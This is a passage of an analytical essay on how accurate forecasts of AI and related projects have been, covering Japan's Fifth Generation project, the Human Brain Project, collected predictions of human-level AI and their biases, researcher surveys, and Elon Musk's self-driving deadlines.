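Hardly anyone used the Fifth Generation technology. In June 1992 ICOT invited foreign scientists to a closed workshop to evaluate the project, and ICOT's *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* (1992) lists Fuchi as chair. This arrangement was unlikely to produce harsh verdicts, so the disappointments the guests recorded deserve some weight. Shapiro (1992), in *Report*, judged that ICOT had reached its technological goals. But he and other supporters had hoped that by then logic programming would have proved superior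 beyond doubt and commercial uses would be well under way, and neither had happened. He also thought the software would die without ICOT's continued support. Gallaire found little practical use of the technology and no direct benefit yet to Japanese computer makers.

### What the date gained and who paid

The government paid the whole research budget. Furukawa gave these figures:

| Stage | Budget (billion yen) | Average per year (billion yen) |
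|---|---|---|
| First three years | 8 | 2.7 |
| Next four years | 22 | 5.5 |
| 1989 to 1991 | 21 | 7.0 |
| Added year, 1992 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the project's total cost at 54.15 billion yen, or about 417 million dollars. This is far less than the "multibillion-dollar effort" described in the Los Angeles Times's later account of the original announcement.

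The ambitious plan won Fuchi a new institute, about 100 young engineers on loan from rival companies and a decade of public money. Nobody knows whether MITI would have given less to a twenty-year plan. The ministry protected itself against a bad forecast, since it set the budget year by year and ICOT planned each stage in detail only when the previous one ended. By the end of the first stage, MITI had spent only about 15 percent of the eventual total.

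However, the leaders lost little funding by missing the larger promise. Annual spending was highest in the stage when they conceded that the AI goals had slipped, and MITI then paid for the extra year and a two-year follow-on project. Officials may have been satisfied with the hardware, or they may never have taken the talk of human intelligence seriously. Taxpayers and the companies that lent engineers bore most of the cost, although the companies got back people who understood parallel computers.

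### An exaggerated forecast of a rival's progress

The ten-year plan also led to funding for people outside the project. *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (Bibel, 1992) called several Western programmes a direct consequence of the Japanese one, including MCC (a research consortium of American companies), the European Community's ESPRIT and Britain's Alvey programme. Muehlhauser notes that the British response restored AI funding that the government had cut after a critical report in 1973.

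Andrew Pollack covered the project's end for the *New York Times* in *'Fifth Generation' Became Japan's Lost Generation* (June 1992). He reported that some American computer scientists privately thought their colleagues had perhaps overstated the project's scope and the threat it posed, in order to get more research money from their own government. Jessica Taylor used this article in her essay on AI timelines.

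Pollack's sources were anonymous and spoke ten years later, when the threat was easy to dismiss. McCarthy's review is better evidence, because he wrote in 1983 that Western computer scientists were using the project to spur on "their colleagues and their governments". He complained of apocalyptic language suggesting that only one country's computer industry could survive, but did not accuse anyone of lying. Feigenbaum knew the Japanese researchers well and may have believed his own forecast, though his field stood to gain if Washington believed it too.

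Scientists also risk less by overstating a rival's progress than by overstating their own. If Japan's machine never appeared, Japan would be blamed, and the American scientists who had warned about the machine would keep their grants.

According to Pollack, Fuchi told the closing conference that outsiders had inflated the project's aims at the start, which made its results look like a failure. Bibel agreed that the public had mistaken a long-term vision for the final targets. There is some evidence for this. Fuchi had publicly rejected Feigenbaum's examples in 1984, and Gaines describes how the press confused the project with a separate Japanese programme to build fast scientific supercomputers.

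Fuchi's defence holds for the fishing fleets, but the promise to match human intelligence came from Moto-oka while he chaired the project's main committee, not from outsiders. In 1989 the leaders themselves admitted that they had fallen short of what they had anticipated.

### Markram's ten-year brain

The Human Brain Project tried to simulate a brain rather than write an intelligent program, but simulation is one proposed route to human-level intelligence. A computer that reproduced the workings of a human brain in enough detail might also reproduce its thinking, even if nobody understood how the thinking arose.

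Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, told the TEDGlobal conference in July 2009 that it was possible to build a human brain within ten years. He said that if his team succeeded, it would send a hologram to speak to the audience. He was already directing the Blue Brain Project, which built its simulation up from single cells. His team recorded the shapes and electrical behaviour of neurons in slices of rat brain, wrote equations for each type of neuron, estimated where the cells connected and used a supercomputer to calculate how the cells affected one another.

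By 2009 the team had modelled a piece of rat cortex with about 10,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, or 8.6 million times as many. To reach that size in ten years, the model would have had to double 23 times, or about once every five months. In 2015 the team published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons, so the model had doubled less than twice in the first six years.

Neuron counts arguably understate Markram's progress, because most of the early work went into the method, and a team with a reliable method and a bigger computer can enlarge a model quickly. But size was not the only obstacle. In 1986 biologists published a wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, and 25 years later nobody could simulate the worm's full behaviour from it. A wiring diagram doesn't show how strongly the cells affect one another or how those effects change with experience.

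### The award and the open letter

In January 2013 the European Commission chose the Human Brain Project and one other project from six finalists for large research grants. Each winner could expect up to a billion euros over ten years, about half from the European Union and the rest from national governments and other partners. Applicants almost had to offer a bold vision, so the competition probably favoured optimists, much as picking the lowest bid favours low estimates.

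In its announcement, the Commission described developing the most detailed model of the brain, but it did not promise a complete simulation by Markram's date of 2019 or by any other year. It also paid in stages, beginning with 54 million euros for the first two and a half years. The reviewers therefore seem to have discounted Markram's forecast and backed the project anyway. His claim had still drawn public attention to the proposal, and he did not need the reviewers to believe all of it.

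In July 2014, after the work had begun, more than 150 neuroscientists sent the Commission an open letter, which hundreds more later signed. The immediate cause was a plan to drop research on cognition from the core of the project. The signatories argued that the project was too narrow, opaquely managed and at serious risk of failing. They asked for an independent review and threatened to boycott the project if they didn't get one. Peter Dayan, a computational neuroscientist at University College London, called the aim of a large-scale simulation of the human brain "radically premature".

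The signatories had interests of their own, since national money for the project might come out of other neuroscience budgets. But a mediation committee under Wolfgang Marquardt, head of the German research centre at Jülich, largely supported them in March 2015. It called for new management and a narrower set of goals, and criticised both the project's leaders and the Commission for encouraging unrealistic expectations, including the idea of simulating the whole brain within ten years.

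By then, the project's board had voted to dissolve the three-man executive committee that included Markram. Katrin Amunts, a neuroscientist at Jülich, later became scientific director, and the project focused on tools that other researchers could share.

The Human Brain Project closed in September 2023 without a working simulation of a human brain. It had produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, two computers with circuits modelled on neurons, and EBRAINS, an online platform for brain data and simulation software. Some of its researchers had also built simplified models of individual patients' brains to help surgeons plan epilepsy operations.

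The Human Brain Project cost about 607 million euros, of which European taxpayers paid about 406 million through the European Union. Articles that put the award at a billion or more give the planned figure. Markram lost his position because the project missed its goal, a heavier consequence than Fuchi faced. Even so, the Swiss government kept funding Blue Brain until the end of 2024.

### Missed goals and replaced goals

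Both projects look on time or very late, depending on the goal used to judge them. The ratios below assume that nobody has yet built human-level AI or fully simulated a human brain.

| Goal | Time given | Outcome | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype with a thousand processors | 10 years from 1982 | About 1,000 across several machines | At most 1.1 |
| Machine intelligence to match a person's | 10 years from 1982 | Not reached | At least 4.4 |
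| Simulated human brain | 10 years from 2009 | Not reached | At least 1.7 |
| Shared tools for brain research | 10 years from 2013 | In use by 2023 | About 1 |

The goals that the teams met had been in their plans from the start. Japan's original plan included the thousand processors, and the Human Brain Project's first proposal included shared computing platforms. As the deadlines approached, the leaders kept the parts that engineers could deliver and stopped describing the rest as the purpose of the work.

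Some of these changes to the goals were public. Fuchi told American reporters in 1989 that the main goal was now parallel processing, and the European mediators published their report. A less open change came in the final accounts. ICOT's 1992 overview describes the aim as a new technology combining knowledge processing with parallel processing and does not mention matching human intelligence, so anyone who took the goals from that document would record a success.

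Commercial use of Japan's machines was never part of the project's formal target. Shapiro and Gallaire said they had expected it and reported that it had not arrived, so it counts as an unfulfilled hope of the project's supporters. A fair tally needs the goal as the leaders stated it when they asked for the money, and the date of any later change.

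## Collected forecasts of human-level AI and who made them

A few famous founders and two state projects are too few cases to give a base rate. The best-known attempt to collect more began at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. It paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature for predictions about AI since 1950. They found 257, many of them philosophical claims, such as that computers can't think because they have no bodies. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed the 95 that gave some idea of when human-level AI would arrive.

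### Turning statements into dates

Few of the 95 forecasts named a clear date, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He used the year a forecaster gave a 50% chance, the middle of a range, or the median answer if the entry was a survey. A survey of dozens of researchers therefore counted the same as one journalist's guess. If a forecast was only for a machine somewhat below or above human level, Armstrong used its date unchanged, because the list had about equal numbers of each.

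These rules left a lot to Armstrong's judgement. "Within forty years" could mean a forecast of 20 years, the midpoint of the range, or of 40 years, its end. In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong released the list and invited others to work out their own dates. The list included his own 2007 forecast of human-level AI in 2207, which he no longer believed.

AI Impacts took up the invitation and produced a cleaned version with 65 forecasts, described in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. The group removed duplicates, surveys, repeated forecasts by the same person within ten years and some entries that weren't about human-level AI, and added a few forecasts that Wang and Potter had missed. The median of Armstrong's dates stayed at 2030. AI Impacts also dated the forecasts by the earliest year by which each person implied that AI would more likely than not exist, which gave a median of 2037.

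### Always about twenty years away

The most common forecast, made in 34 of the 95 cases, put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. In his first write-up, *AI timeline predictions* (2012), Armstrong added that half of the forecasts of 75 years or less fell between 15 and 30 years.

The popular forecast that AI is twenty years away is suspicious because the predicted wait should depend on when the forecast is made. Someone who expected AI in 1990 should have said thirty years in 1960 and ten years in 1980, unless something had changed her mind. In the cleaned data, forecasts from before 2000 and later ones gave similar waits. However, most of the forecasts were made within twenty years of one another, so there was little time for the waits to change. The exceptions were six forecasts from before 1980, all with waits shorter than the median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling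 below the median, the chance that all six would do so is about 1 in 64.

By 2012, the predicted dates of 15 forecasts had passed. These forecasts had predicted waits that followed much the same pattern as those in the forecasts that were still open, and Armstrong and Sotala took this as a sign that newer forecasters were repeating old mistakes. But the pattern would look the same if the newer forecasters were right, because someone who predicts every year that human-level AI is twenty years away will be correct once, twenty years before it arrives.

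One explanation for the habit of predicting AI in about twenty years is that forecasters get credit for working on something important, but will have retired before anyone can show that the date was wrong. This would be a form of signalling, but it would favour dates that are safely far off over early ones. Another explanation is the Maes-Garreau law, named after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. According to this law, people predict that AI will arrive just before the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death.

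Armstrong and Sotala tested the Maes-Garreau law on 55 forecasts for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy. Only 12 of the dates, or 22 percent, fell within five years of the expected death. Some of those may be coincidences, since a sixty-year-old who expects to live to eighty and predicts AI in twenty years will fit the law whatever her reasons.

AI Impacts ran a more direct test by comparing forecasters' ages with how many years away they put human-level AI. If the law were true, older people would give much shorter waits. Among people who expected to live to 80, a 30-year-old would say fifty years and a 60-year-old would say twenty. The correlation was −0.017, practically zero. This result also counts against the idea that people choose dates just after they retire, since older forecasters could then safely name earlier dates than younger ones.

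A simpler possibility is that people choose a number that sounds reasonable. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes a similar rule, Platt's law, that AI is always thirty years away. He suggests that this answer suits people who have no detailed view and want to say that AI is distant but not impossible.

### A misread column

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts gave almost the same answers. Of the 62 forecasts they attributed to experts, 34 percent put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, compared with 39 percent of the other 33. This suggested that expertise in AI did not help people predict when human-level AI would arrive.

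In 2016 Katja Grace explained on the AI Impacts blog that this comparison rested on a mistake. The public data had a column for how each person had reached the forecast, with labels such as "outside view", "causal model" and "expert authority", but no column for expertise. "Expert authority" appeared on exactly 62 entries, and Sotala thought that he and Armstrong must have misread it to mean that the forecaster was an expert.

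The label "expert" seems to have covered experts who gave a date without reasons and non-experts who relied on experts' opinions. AI researchers who gave reasons therefore counted as non-experts, including Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter, who both worked on AGI. Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the *Life* article about Shakey, counted as an expert. Five people, including I. J. Good, Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, appeared in both groups.

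Armstrong and Sotala agreed with Grace, so their finding that experts and non-experts make the same forecasts doesn't stand. She saw only about ten entries that were obviously in the wrong group, but thought this was enough to make the result nearly useless as evidence about experts. Armstrong then produced a new comparison, using AI Impacts' dates and its division of forecasters by field:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
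|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All groups | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong gave only percentages, but they fit these counts of people whose forecasts fell in the 10-to-25-year range: 7 of 13 AGI researchers, 6 of 22 other AI researchers, 7 of 15 futurists and 1 of 8 others. With so few people, chance could explain much of the difference between groups. If we shuffled the 35 forecasts by AGI and other AI researchers at random, the AGI group would get seven or more in that range about one time in nine.

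The new figures also suggest a weaker tendency to predict that human-level AI is about twenty years away. In the original data, 36 percent of forecasts fell within a ten-year range, but in the new comparison the same share was spread over about fifteen years.

### Why AGI researchers named earlier dates

For forecasts made since 2000, AI Impacts found a median date of 2033 among AGI researchers and 2051 among other AI researchers. The median was about 2030 for the six futurists and 2101 for the six people in none of these groups. In *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, Grace (2015) calculated that about 85 percent of the AGI researchers gave an earlier date than the median AI researcher. She offered three explanations: the planning fallacy, expertise and selection.

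AGI researchers were forecasting the success of their own projects, so the planning fallacy should have affected them more than it affected colleagues in fields such as computer vision. But they may have known something their colleagues had yet to learn. In that case their earlier dates were more accurate, and we should trust them more.

Selection can produce the same gap even if nobody misjudges the evidence, exaggerates or changes their mind. Suppose 100 equally well-informed AI researchers expect human-level AI at dates spread evenly between 2030 and 2070, and the 20 with the earliest dates decide to work on AGI. Their median date is 2034 and the median for the other 80 is 2054, a gap of 20 years.

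The median of all 100 researchers in this example is 2050, so the AGI group's median is 16 years earlier than the whole field's, and the other researchers' median is 4 years later. AI Impacts argued for the same reason that most of the bias should be in the smaller, selected group. It treated the observed gaps as a rough upper limit on the bias, which would be about two decades for AGI researchers compared with other AI researchers, and several more decades for AI researchers compared with everyone else.

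Selection matters more when the optimists also make more forecasts. Of the 41 forecasts since 2000 that AI Impacts could sort by field, AGI researchers made 13, or nearly a third, although they were a small part of the AI field. About 80 percent of the surveys it had recorded targeted AI or AGI researchers. The median of all these forecasts reflects whom the collectors happened to include as well as what the field believed.

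Grace hoped that the spread of the forecasts might distinguish the three explanations. If AGI researchers underestimated every wait by the same fraction, the gap would grow with the wait. For example, halving waits of 10, 40 and 120 years would produce gaps of 5, 20 and 60 years. In a later comparison, AI Impacts found a gap of about 5 years between the most optimistic members of each group and at least 60 years between the least optimistic. This fits the planning fallacy well, but selection also widens the gap. In the example of the 100 researchers, it grows from 8 years at the early end to 32 at the late end. Grace concluded that the graphs were not enough to distinguish the explanations.

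Other evidence weakens the case for large differences between fields. A survey by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) found that computer scientists and other academics held similar views, though AI Impacts hadn't examined the survey in detail. The forecasts in the collection also span more than a decade, and AI Impacts did not check whether the AGI researchers made theirs earlier than the others did. If so, they would have given earlier dates even if they expected human-level AI to take the same number of years.

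### Public statements and surveys

People who volunteered a forecast in public gave earlier dates than similar people who answered surveys. AI Impacts matched seven surveys with public statements by people from the same fields. Three of the survey medians fell inside the range for the matching statements, but those ranges were up to 32 years wide, so these comparisons reveal little. The other four were clearer:

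| Survey | Median of similar public statements | Survey median | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel's interviews with AI researchers | 2051 | 2062 | 11 years later |
| Kruel's interviews with AGI researchers | 2033 | 2031 | 2 years earlier |
| AGI conference, 2009 | 2033 | 2040 | 7 years later |
| Bainbridge, mostly people outside AI | 2062 | 2085 | 23 years later |

The surveys gave dates about ten years later, on average, than the public statements did. The true gap may be larger, because survey takers gave the year by which they thought human-level AI had even odds of arriving, while people making statements often gave a later year by which they felt sure it would arrive. But the largest difference comes from a group with few public statements. AI Impacts also counted blogger Alexander Kruel's 2011 and 2012 interviews with researchers as both statements and survey answers, so those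 two comparisons are partly between the same people.

*Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* (2013), a post written on Sotala's behalf, also suggests that experts who choose to publish a forecast may differ from those who answer a survey. Its only evidence is the 1972 survey of computer scientists, most of whom predicted a longer wait than the founders had expected.

Selection by publication can explain this gap, but selection into the field can't, because the people on both sides work in the same fields. AI Impacts imagines ten people who each expect AI in a different decade of this century and each write a book about the year 2050. Only the five who expect AI before 2050 will mention it. The median of all ten dates is about 2050, but the median of the five published dates is about 2025, even though no writer has misjudged or exaggerated anything.

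People also tend to speak up when they disagree with common opinion, which could make both very early and very late forecasts more visible. But people who think AI is close have more reason to worry about its effects, and publishers have more reason to print their warnings. Surveys take little effort to answer, so they also attract people who don't much care about the question.

Signalling is harder to test, because nobody collected public and private dates from the same people. Kruel's interviews provide a partial test. He asked everyone similar questions, so his interviewees did not need a striking date to be heard, but they did have an audience, because he published their answers under their names. If an audience were enough to make people name early dates, the AI researchers he interviewed should have done so. Their median was 2062, later than that of any comparable group except Bainbridge's.

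His AGI researchers gave a median of 2031, so the two groups differed by 31 years even though they addressed the same audience. AGI researchers also gave early dates when surveyed. Nearly half of 60 participants at their 2011 conference expected AGI before 2030, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines*. Their optimism therefore doesn't seem to depend much on whether they are speaking in public. They may have been signalling to one another, or to funders who would hear about the results, but sincere optimism is a simpler explanation.

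These data suggest that a forecaster's field matters more than whether the forecast is public. Forecasts by AGI researchers and other AI researchers differ by about two decades, while public and non-public forecasts differ by about one. But few of these forecasters were asking investors for large sums at the time, so the result may not apply to the heads of today's AI companies.

### A few circles of acquaintances

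Muehlhauser raised a more basic objection to the collection. He sorted the 65 forecasts by where they came from and found that a few groups supplied most of them:

- 5 came from the earliest AI scientists, before 1971.
- 18 came from a close-knit set of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s.
- 23 came from Kruel's interviews.

Muehlhauser lists another 29 forecasts as "other", but the number was probably 19. The three named groups add up to 46, so 29 others would make a total of 75 rather than 65. A total of 65 also matches his figure of about 70 percent for the named groups, since 46 is 71 percent of 65.

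The collectors worked for MIRI, which had links to two of these groups. MIRI had created the website LessWrong, where Kruel published most of his interviews, and one of its founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had been active on one of the futurists' mailing lists. Muehlhauser suspected that people with other contacts, for example in machine learning, would have found a different set of forecasts. While reading about the history of AI, he came across several that were not in the collection.

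Kruel's interviewees were at least varied, and included the mathematician Timothy Gowers, the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson and a historian. The futurists, by contrast, had discussed the subject with one another for years, so 18 similar dates from them are much weaker evidence than 18 from strangers. If one of them had persuaded the rest that computers would match the brain by 2030, their dates would all rest on the same argument.

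The collectors found only three individual forecasts from between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. These are too few to show whether optimism rose during the boom of the early 1980s, when companies spent heavily on expert systems.

Kruel's interviews make up about half of the forecasts since 2000. Many of the forecasts that AI Impacts called public statements are therefore answers to an interviewer, which should make the gap between statements and surveys look smaller than it is.

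### Founders who were building AGI

Very few people in the collection were project leaders. Ben Goertzel, Peter Voss and Shane Legg led AGI projects between 2000 and 2015.

Goertzel, who was developing an AGI system called Novamente, argued in a 2006 talk that AGI could arrive within ten years if people really tried. That period ended in 2016, and if human-level AI still hasn't been built, the slip ratio is at least 2. But Goertzel can reply that people didn't try hard enough, so his claim is closer to an aspiration than a forecast.

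In a 2007 talk, Voss predicted, without any such condition, that human-level AI would arrive in less than ten years and probably less than five, according to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*. He thought that other researchers were following needlessly difficult routes and that shortcuts probably existed. That reasoning is an inside view, and it is also the kind that leads someone to start a company, so the planning fallacy and selection could both have contributed to his forecast.

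Legg made his forecast in 2009, the year before he co-founded the AI company DeepMind. After studying the progress of neuroscience and AI and what remained to be done, he gave 2028 as his expected date (the average of the years he thought possible, weighted by their probability). In 2012, when he was helping to run DeepMind, he said he still agreed with that forecast, so he had not pushed the date back as three years passed.

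His forecast was also for 19 years ahead, within the popular range of 16 to 25 years. So a forecaster can work through the evidence and still give the stereotyped answer, and we can infer little about any one person's reasoning from that answer's popularity.

The table compares Voss and Legg with some of the other forecasters on AI Impacts' list, most of whom had no AGI project of their own. The forecasters did not all predict exactly the same kind of machine, and the ratios assume that none of these machines exists yet.

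| Forecaster | Year made | Forecast | Slip ratio in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hans Moravec | 1978 | 1988, if software kept pace with hardware | At least 4.8 |
| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | Before 2023 | At least 1.1 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 1996 | 2021 | At least 1.2 |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2005 | 2029 | Still open |
| Peter Voss | 2007 | Probably by 2012, and before 2017 | At least 3.8 for 2012 and 1.9 for 2017 |
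| Shane Legg | 2009 | 2028 on average | Still open |
| Richard Sutton | 2015 | Even odds by 2040 | Still open |

Voss and Goertzel predicted shorter waits than the others who made forecasts after 1990. This fits the planning fallacy, since they were describing their own work, but two founders are far too few to establish a pattern, and Legg predicted a wait nearly twice as long. The collection also leaves out any founders who expected AGI to take fifty years and never said so.

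### What surveyed researchers expect

Surveys avoid some of these problems because the organisers choose whom to ask. AI Impacts has run the largest, inviting researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In 2016, 352 of them answered, and their median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2061. Grace, Stewart and colleagues put the same question to 2,778 researchers in October 2023, and the median was 2047 (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The median has since moved to 2042.

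The expected wait for human-level AI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 24 in 2023, although only seven years had passed. In the 1960s, by contrast, I. J. Good pushed his date later by more years than had passed since his earlier forecast. If human-level AI arrives in 2042, the 2016 median will have been much too late, with a slip ratio of 26 ÷ 45, or about 0.6.

The shift also bears on why AGI researchers gave earlier dates. Between 2016 and the latest figure, the surveyed researchers' forecast moved from 2061 about two thirds of the way to 2033, the median for AGI researchers in the older collection. We would expect this if the AGI researchers had known something their colleagues learned later. We would also expect it if the success of recent products had made everyone more optimistic, whether or not the AGI researchers had good reasons at the time.

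The wording of the question can affect forecasts more than several years of progress. In 2016 AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. This seems nearly the same question, but the median answer was 2138, 77 years later. Alexander suggests that many respondents had never thought about the matter and made up an answer on the spot.

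He also checked how the surveys did on 32 narrower milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay. By his count in 2023, the 2016 respondents had predicted dates that were too early for six milestones and too late for six. The 2022 respondents' dates were too late for all nine milestones that AI had reached. Three months after that survey ended, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which met five milestones that the respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

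Part of the reason may be that respondents gave similar waits in each AI Impacts survey. The surveys were six years apart, and the forecast date for the typical milestone moved three years later, half as far as it would have moved if the waits had stayed the same. The 2016 forecast of seven years for the history essay proved right, but a similar forecast in 2022 was too long because the work was almost done.

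Specialist forecasters have also predicted dates that were too late. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-range questions, when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that the experts said 2030 and the superforecasters 2035. A Google system did it in July 2025, so the slip ratios were about 0.4 for the experts and 0.2 for the superforecasters.

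These results weaken the case for using surveys to correct public statements. People who make public forecasts give earlier dates than survey respondents, but the respondents' dates have recently been too late for milestones that we can check. Public dates may still be too early for human-level AI, which requires far more than any of those milestones.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel about AGI in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median forecast of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. The definition of AGI is demanding, since the AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

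Both years are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 percent likely. The experts' answers therefore imply roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050, half of 80 percent. They would give it even odds only by some later year.

### Forecasts that are still open

Nobody can yet score the survey medians of 2042, 2047 and 2050, or the forecasts by Kurzweil, Legg and Sutton. Legg's will be hard to score even after 2028, because an average of 2028 is compatible with a large chance of AGI in the 2030s. If 2028 passes without AGI, his forecast will look less accurate but won't have failed as Voss's did. A fair test would need many such forecasts, to see whether events given a 50 percent chance happen about half the time.

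The forecasts of more than 75 years are also unresolved, and most will remain so for the rest of this century unless AGI arrives first. If it does, they will all have been too late.

Forecasters may disagree about whether a machine that many people call AGI is what they predicted. Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has pointed out that forecasts rarely define human-level AI precisely. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) gives an example from Kruel's interviews, in which he asked two researchers about machines roughly as good as humans. Pei Wang took this to mean a machine that processes information by roughly the same principles as a person, even if it behaves differently. Nilsson took it to mean machines that can do about 80 percent of human jobs at least as well as people. A system that automated most office and factory work by methods unlike a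 person's could meet Nilsson's definition without meeting Wang's.

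## Elon Musk's deadlines for self-driving cars and AGI

Few of the people in these collections ran a project, and most gave only one or two dates. Elon Musk runs several companies and has announced hundreds of dates. He has promised self-driving cars for more than ten years, so we can see how he responded each time a date passed.

### The New York Times count

Grind, Ewing and colleagues, in *NYT Analysis*, counted 602 business goals for which Musk had given dates. He met 19 percent of all the goals on time, or 22 percent of those that had come due and 35 percent of those the journalists could grade.

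The 35 percent probably overstates how often Musk meets his dates. Companies like to announce their successes, so a goal with no public update is more likely to have failed. Even so, Musk seems to miss his dates about as often as Buehler's students, who met 30 percent of their predicted dates for a thesis and 37 percent for shorter schoolwork.

陈 (2026) gives the fullest account of the method, in the Chinese-language *马斯克，十五年画了600多张“饼”，实现不到三分之一*. The journalists went through Musk's posts from 2011 to January 2026 and 19 Tesla investor calls held since 2021. They covered Tesla, SpaceX, the social network X, the AI company xAI, Neuralink (which makes brain implants) and the Boring Company (which digs tunnels). They left out podcasts and press interviews, where Musk made some of his best-known forecasts about self-driving cars.

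Most of the 602 goals are not about AI. More than 60, about a tenth, concern self-driving, and about 150 concern SpaceX. The Daily Beast reports that Musk achieved 32 percent of the SpaceX goals within a year of the target date, and 19 percent more than a year late or never. A SpaceX goal met up to a year late therefore seems to count as a success. If the journalists gave his other goals the same leeway, he met fewer than 19 percent of all his goals by the date he named. This may also be why accounts of the count disagree, since 陈 puts the share met on time at three in ten.

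If the same rule applies throughout, then of the goals the journalists could grade, Musk met about 63 percent of those for SpaceX but only about 27 percent of the rest. SpaceX has launched similar rockets many times, so its engineers have a record of comparable projects for much of their work, whereas nobody had such a record for self-driving cars.

The newspaper also found that his success rate had fallen. He set 13 goals in 2015 and met nearly three quarters of them, but in 2020 he set 27 and met fewer than half on schedule. These numbers are small, so the drop could be due to chance. If he met 10 of the 13 and 13 of the 27, randomly shuffling all 40 results would give 2015 ten or more successes about one time in twelve. Some of the 2020 goals also have dates that are still far off, and counting those as unmet lowers that year's rate.

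According to FlowingData, a data visualisation site, Musk has announced a growing number of goals, but the number he achieves each year has changed little in the past five years. His success rate may therefore have fallen because he promises more, rather than because his companies deliver less.

### The self-driving deadlines

Tesla sells driver-assistance software called Full Self-Driving (FSD). Despite the name, the standard version is supervised, meaning the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. Musk's promises were about unsupervised driving, in which nobody has to watch.

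In autumn 2014, Musk expected that within five or six years a person could fall asleep in a Tesla and wake up at the destination. In December 2015, he shortened his estimate to about two years. In October 2016, he promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but Tesla had not shown such a trip by then.

At a company event in April 2019, Musk said he felt "very confident predicting autonomous robo-taxis for Tesla next year", according to SouthGATV's *Elon Musk sets bold goals. But has he delivered?*. He expected a million Teslas to be able to drive themselves by 2020. In January 2021 he was highly confident that a Tesla would drive more reliably than a person that year, and in January 2022 he said he would be shocked if it did not become safer than a person within the year.

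The table compares these promises with two milestones. The more lenient one is carrying passengers with no employee in the car, which Tesla began doing in Austin, Texas, in January 2026. The stricter one is customers' own Teslas driving unsupervised, which had not happened by the start of December 2026.

| Promise | What Tesla offered when the date passed | Slip ratio, driverless rides | Slip ratio, customers' cars |
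|---|---|---|---|
| 2014: sleep in the car within 5 or 6 years | Supervised test software for a few drivers | 1.9 to 2.3 | At least 2.0 to 2.4 |
| 2015: complete autonomy in about 2 years | Supervised steering and speed control | 5.0 | At least 5.5 |
| 2019: robotaxis in 2020 | Supervised test software for a few drivers | 4.0 | At least 4.5 |
| January 2021: better than a human driver that year | Supervised test software for more drivers | 5.4 | At least 6.3 |
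| January 2022: safer than a human driver that year | Supervised software for all North American buyers | 4.3 | At least 5.2 |
| July 2025: unsupervised personal use in some areas that year | Supervised software | Does not apply | At least 3.1 |

In 2021 and 2022, Musk made promises about how well the car would drive rather than about a service, so the ratios for those promises are rough. Tesla could argue that its software became safer than a human driver before the company was ready to remove the supervisor.

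The 2014 forecast was the most accurate of these, and Musk made it when Tesla had done the least work on self-driving. Once his engineers were working on the problem, he expected to solve it within about two years. Over the next decade he kept moving the date back, each time predicting a similar or shorter wait. I. J. Good, by contrast, predicted a longer wait after eight years of slow progress.

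Musk's dates may have been too early because he relied on an inside view. According to the Ninth Circuit's appeal ruling in *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025), a lawsuit by Tesla shareholders, Tesla confirmed in writing to California regulators that Musk was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement" when he gave his dates.

Extrapolating from early progress gives a date that is too early if the first gains are the easiest. Suppose a car needs human help once every 100 miles and must need it only once every 500,000 miles before it can drive alone. If engineers make it ten times better in the first year, and Musk assumes that they will do so every year, he will expect to finish in less than four years. If the improvement then slows to a doubling each year, the work will take about ten years in total.

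These promises all concern nearly the same goal, so a company that solved the problem in 2018 would have met most of them at once. They amount to one miss, with a slip ratio of at least 5, if counted as a single promise made in December 2015.

### Driverless Teslas at the end of 2026

Tesla's driverless service, Robotaxi, grew quickly once it began. Tesla had 42 vehicles on the Texas register of automated vehicles in late May 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip* (2026). By 25 November it had 1,556, according to Tesla Mag's *822 Cybercab contre 734 Model Y*. Just over half were Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. Both sources are enthusiast sites, but they took the figures from the public register. Registration only permits a car to operate, so some of the vehicles may not have been carrying passengers.

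In November Tesla began running the service around the clock in eight cities in Texas and Florida. According to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026), in October the service still covered only parts of each city, kept mostly to slower roads and largely avoided highways. In the San Francisco Bay Area every car still had a safety driver.

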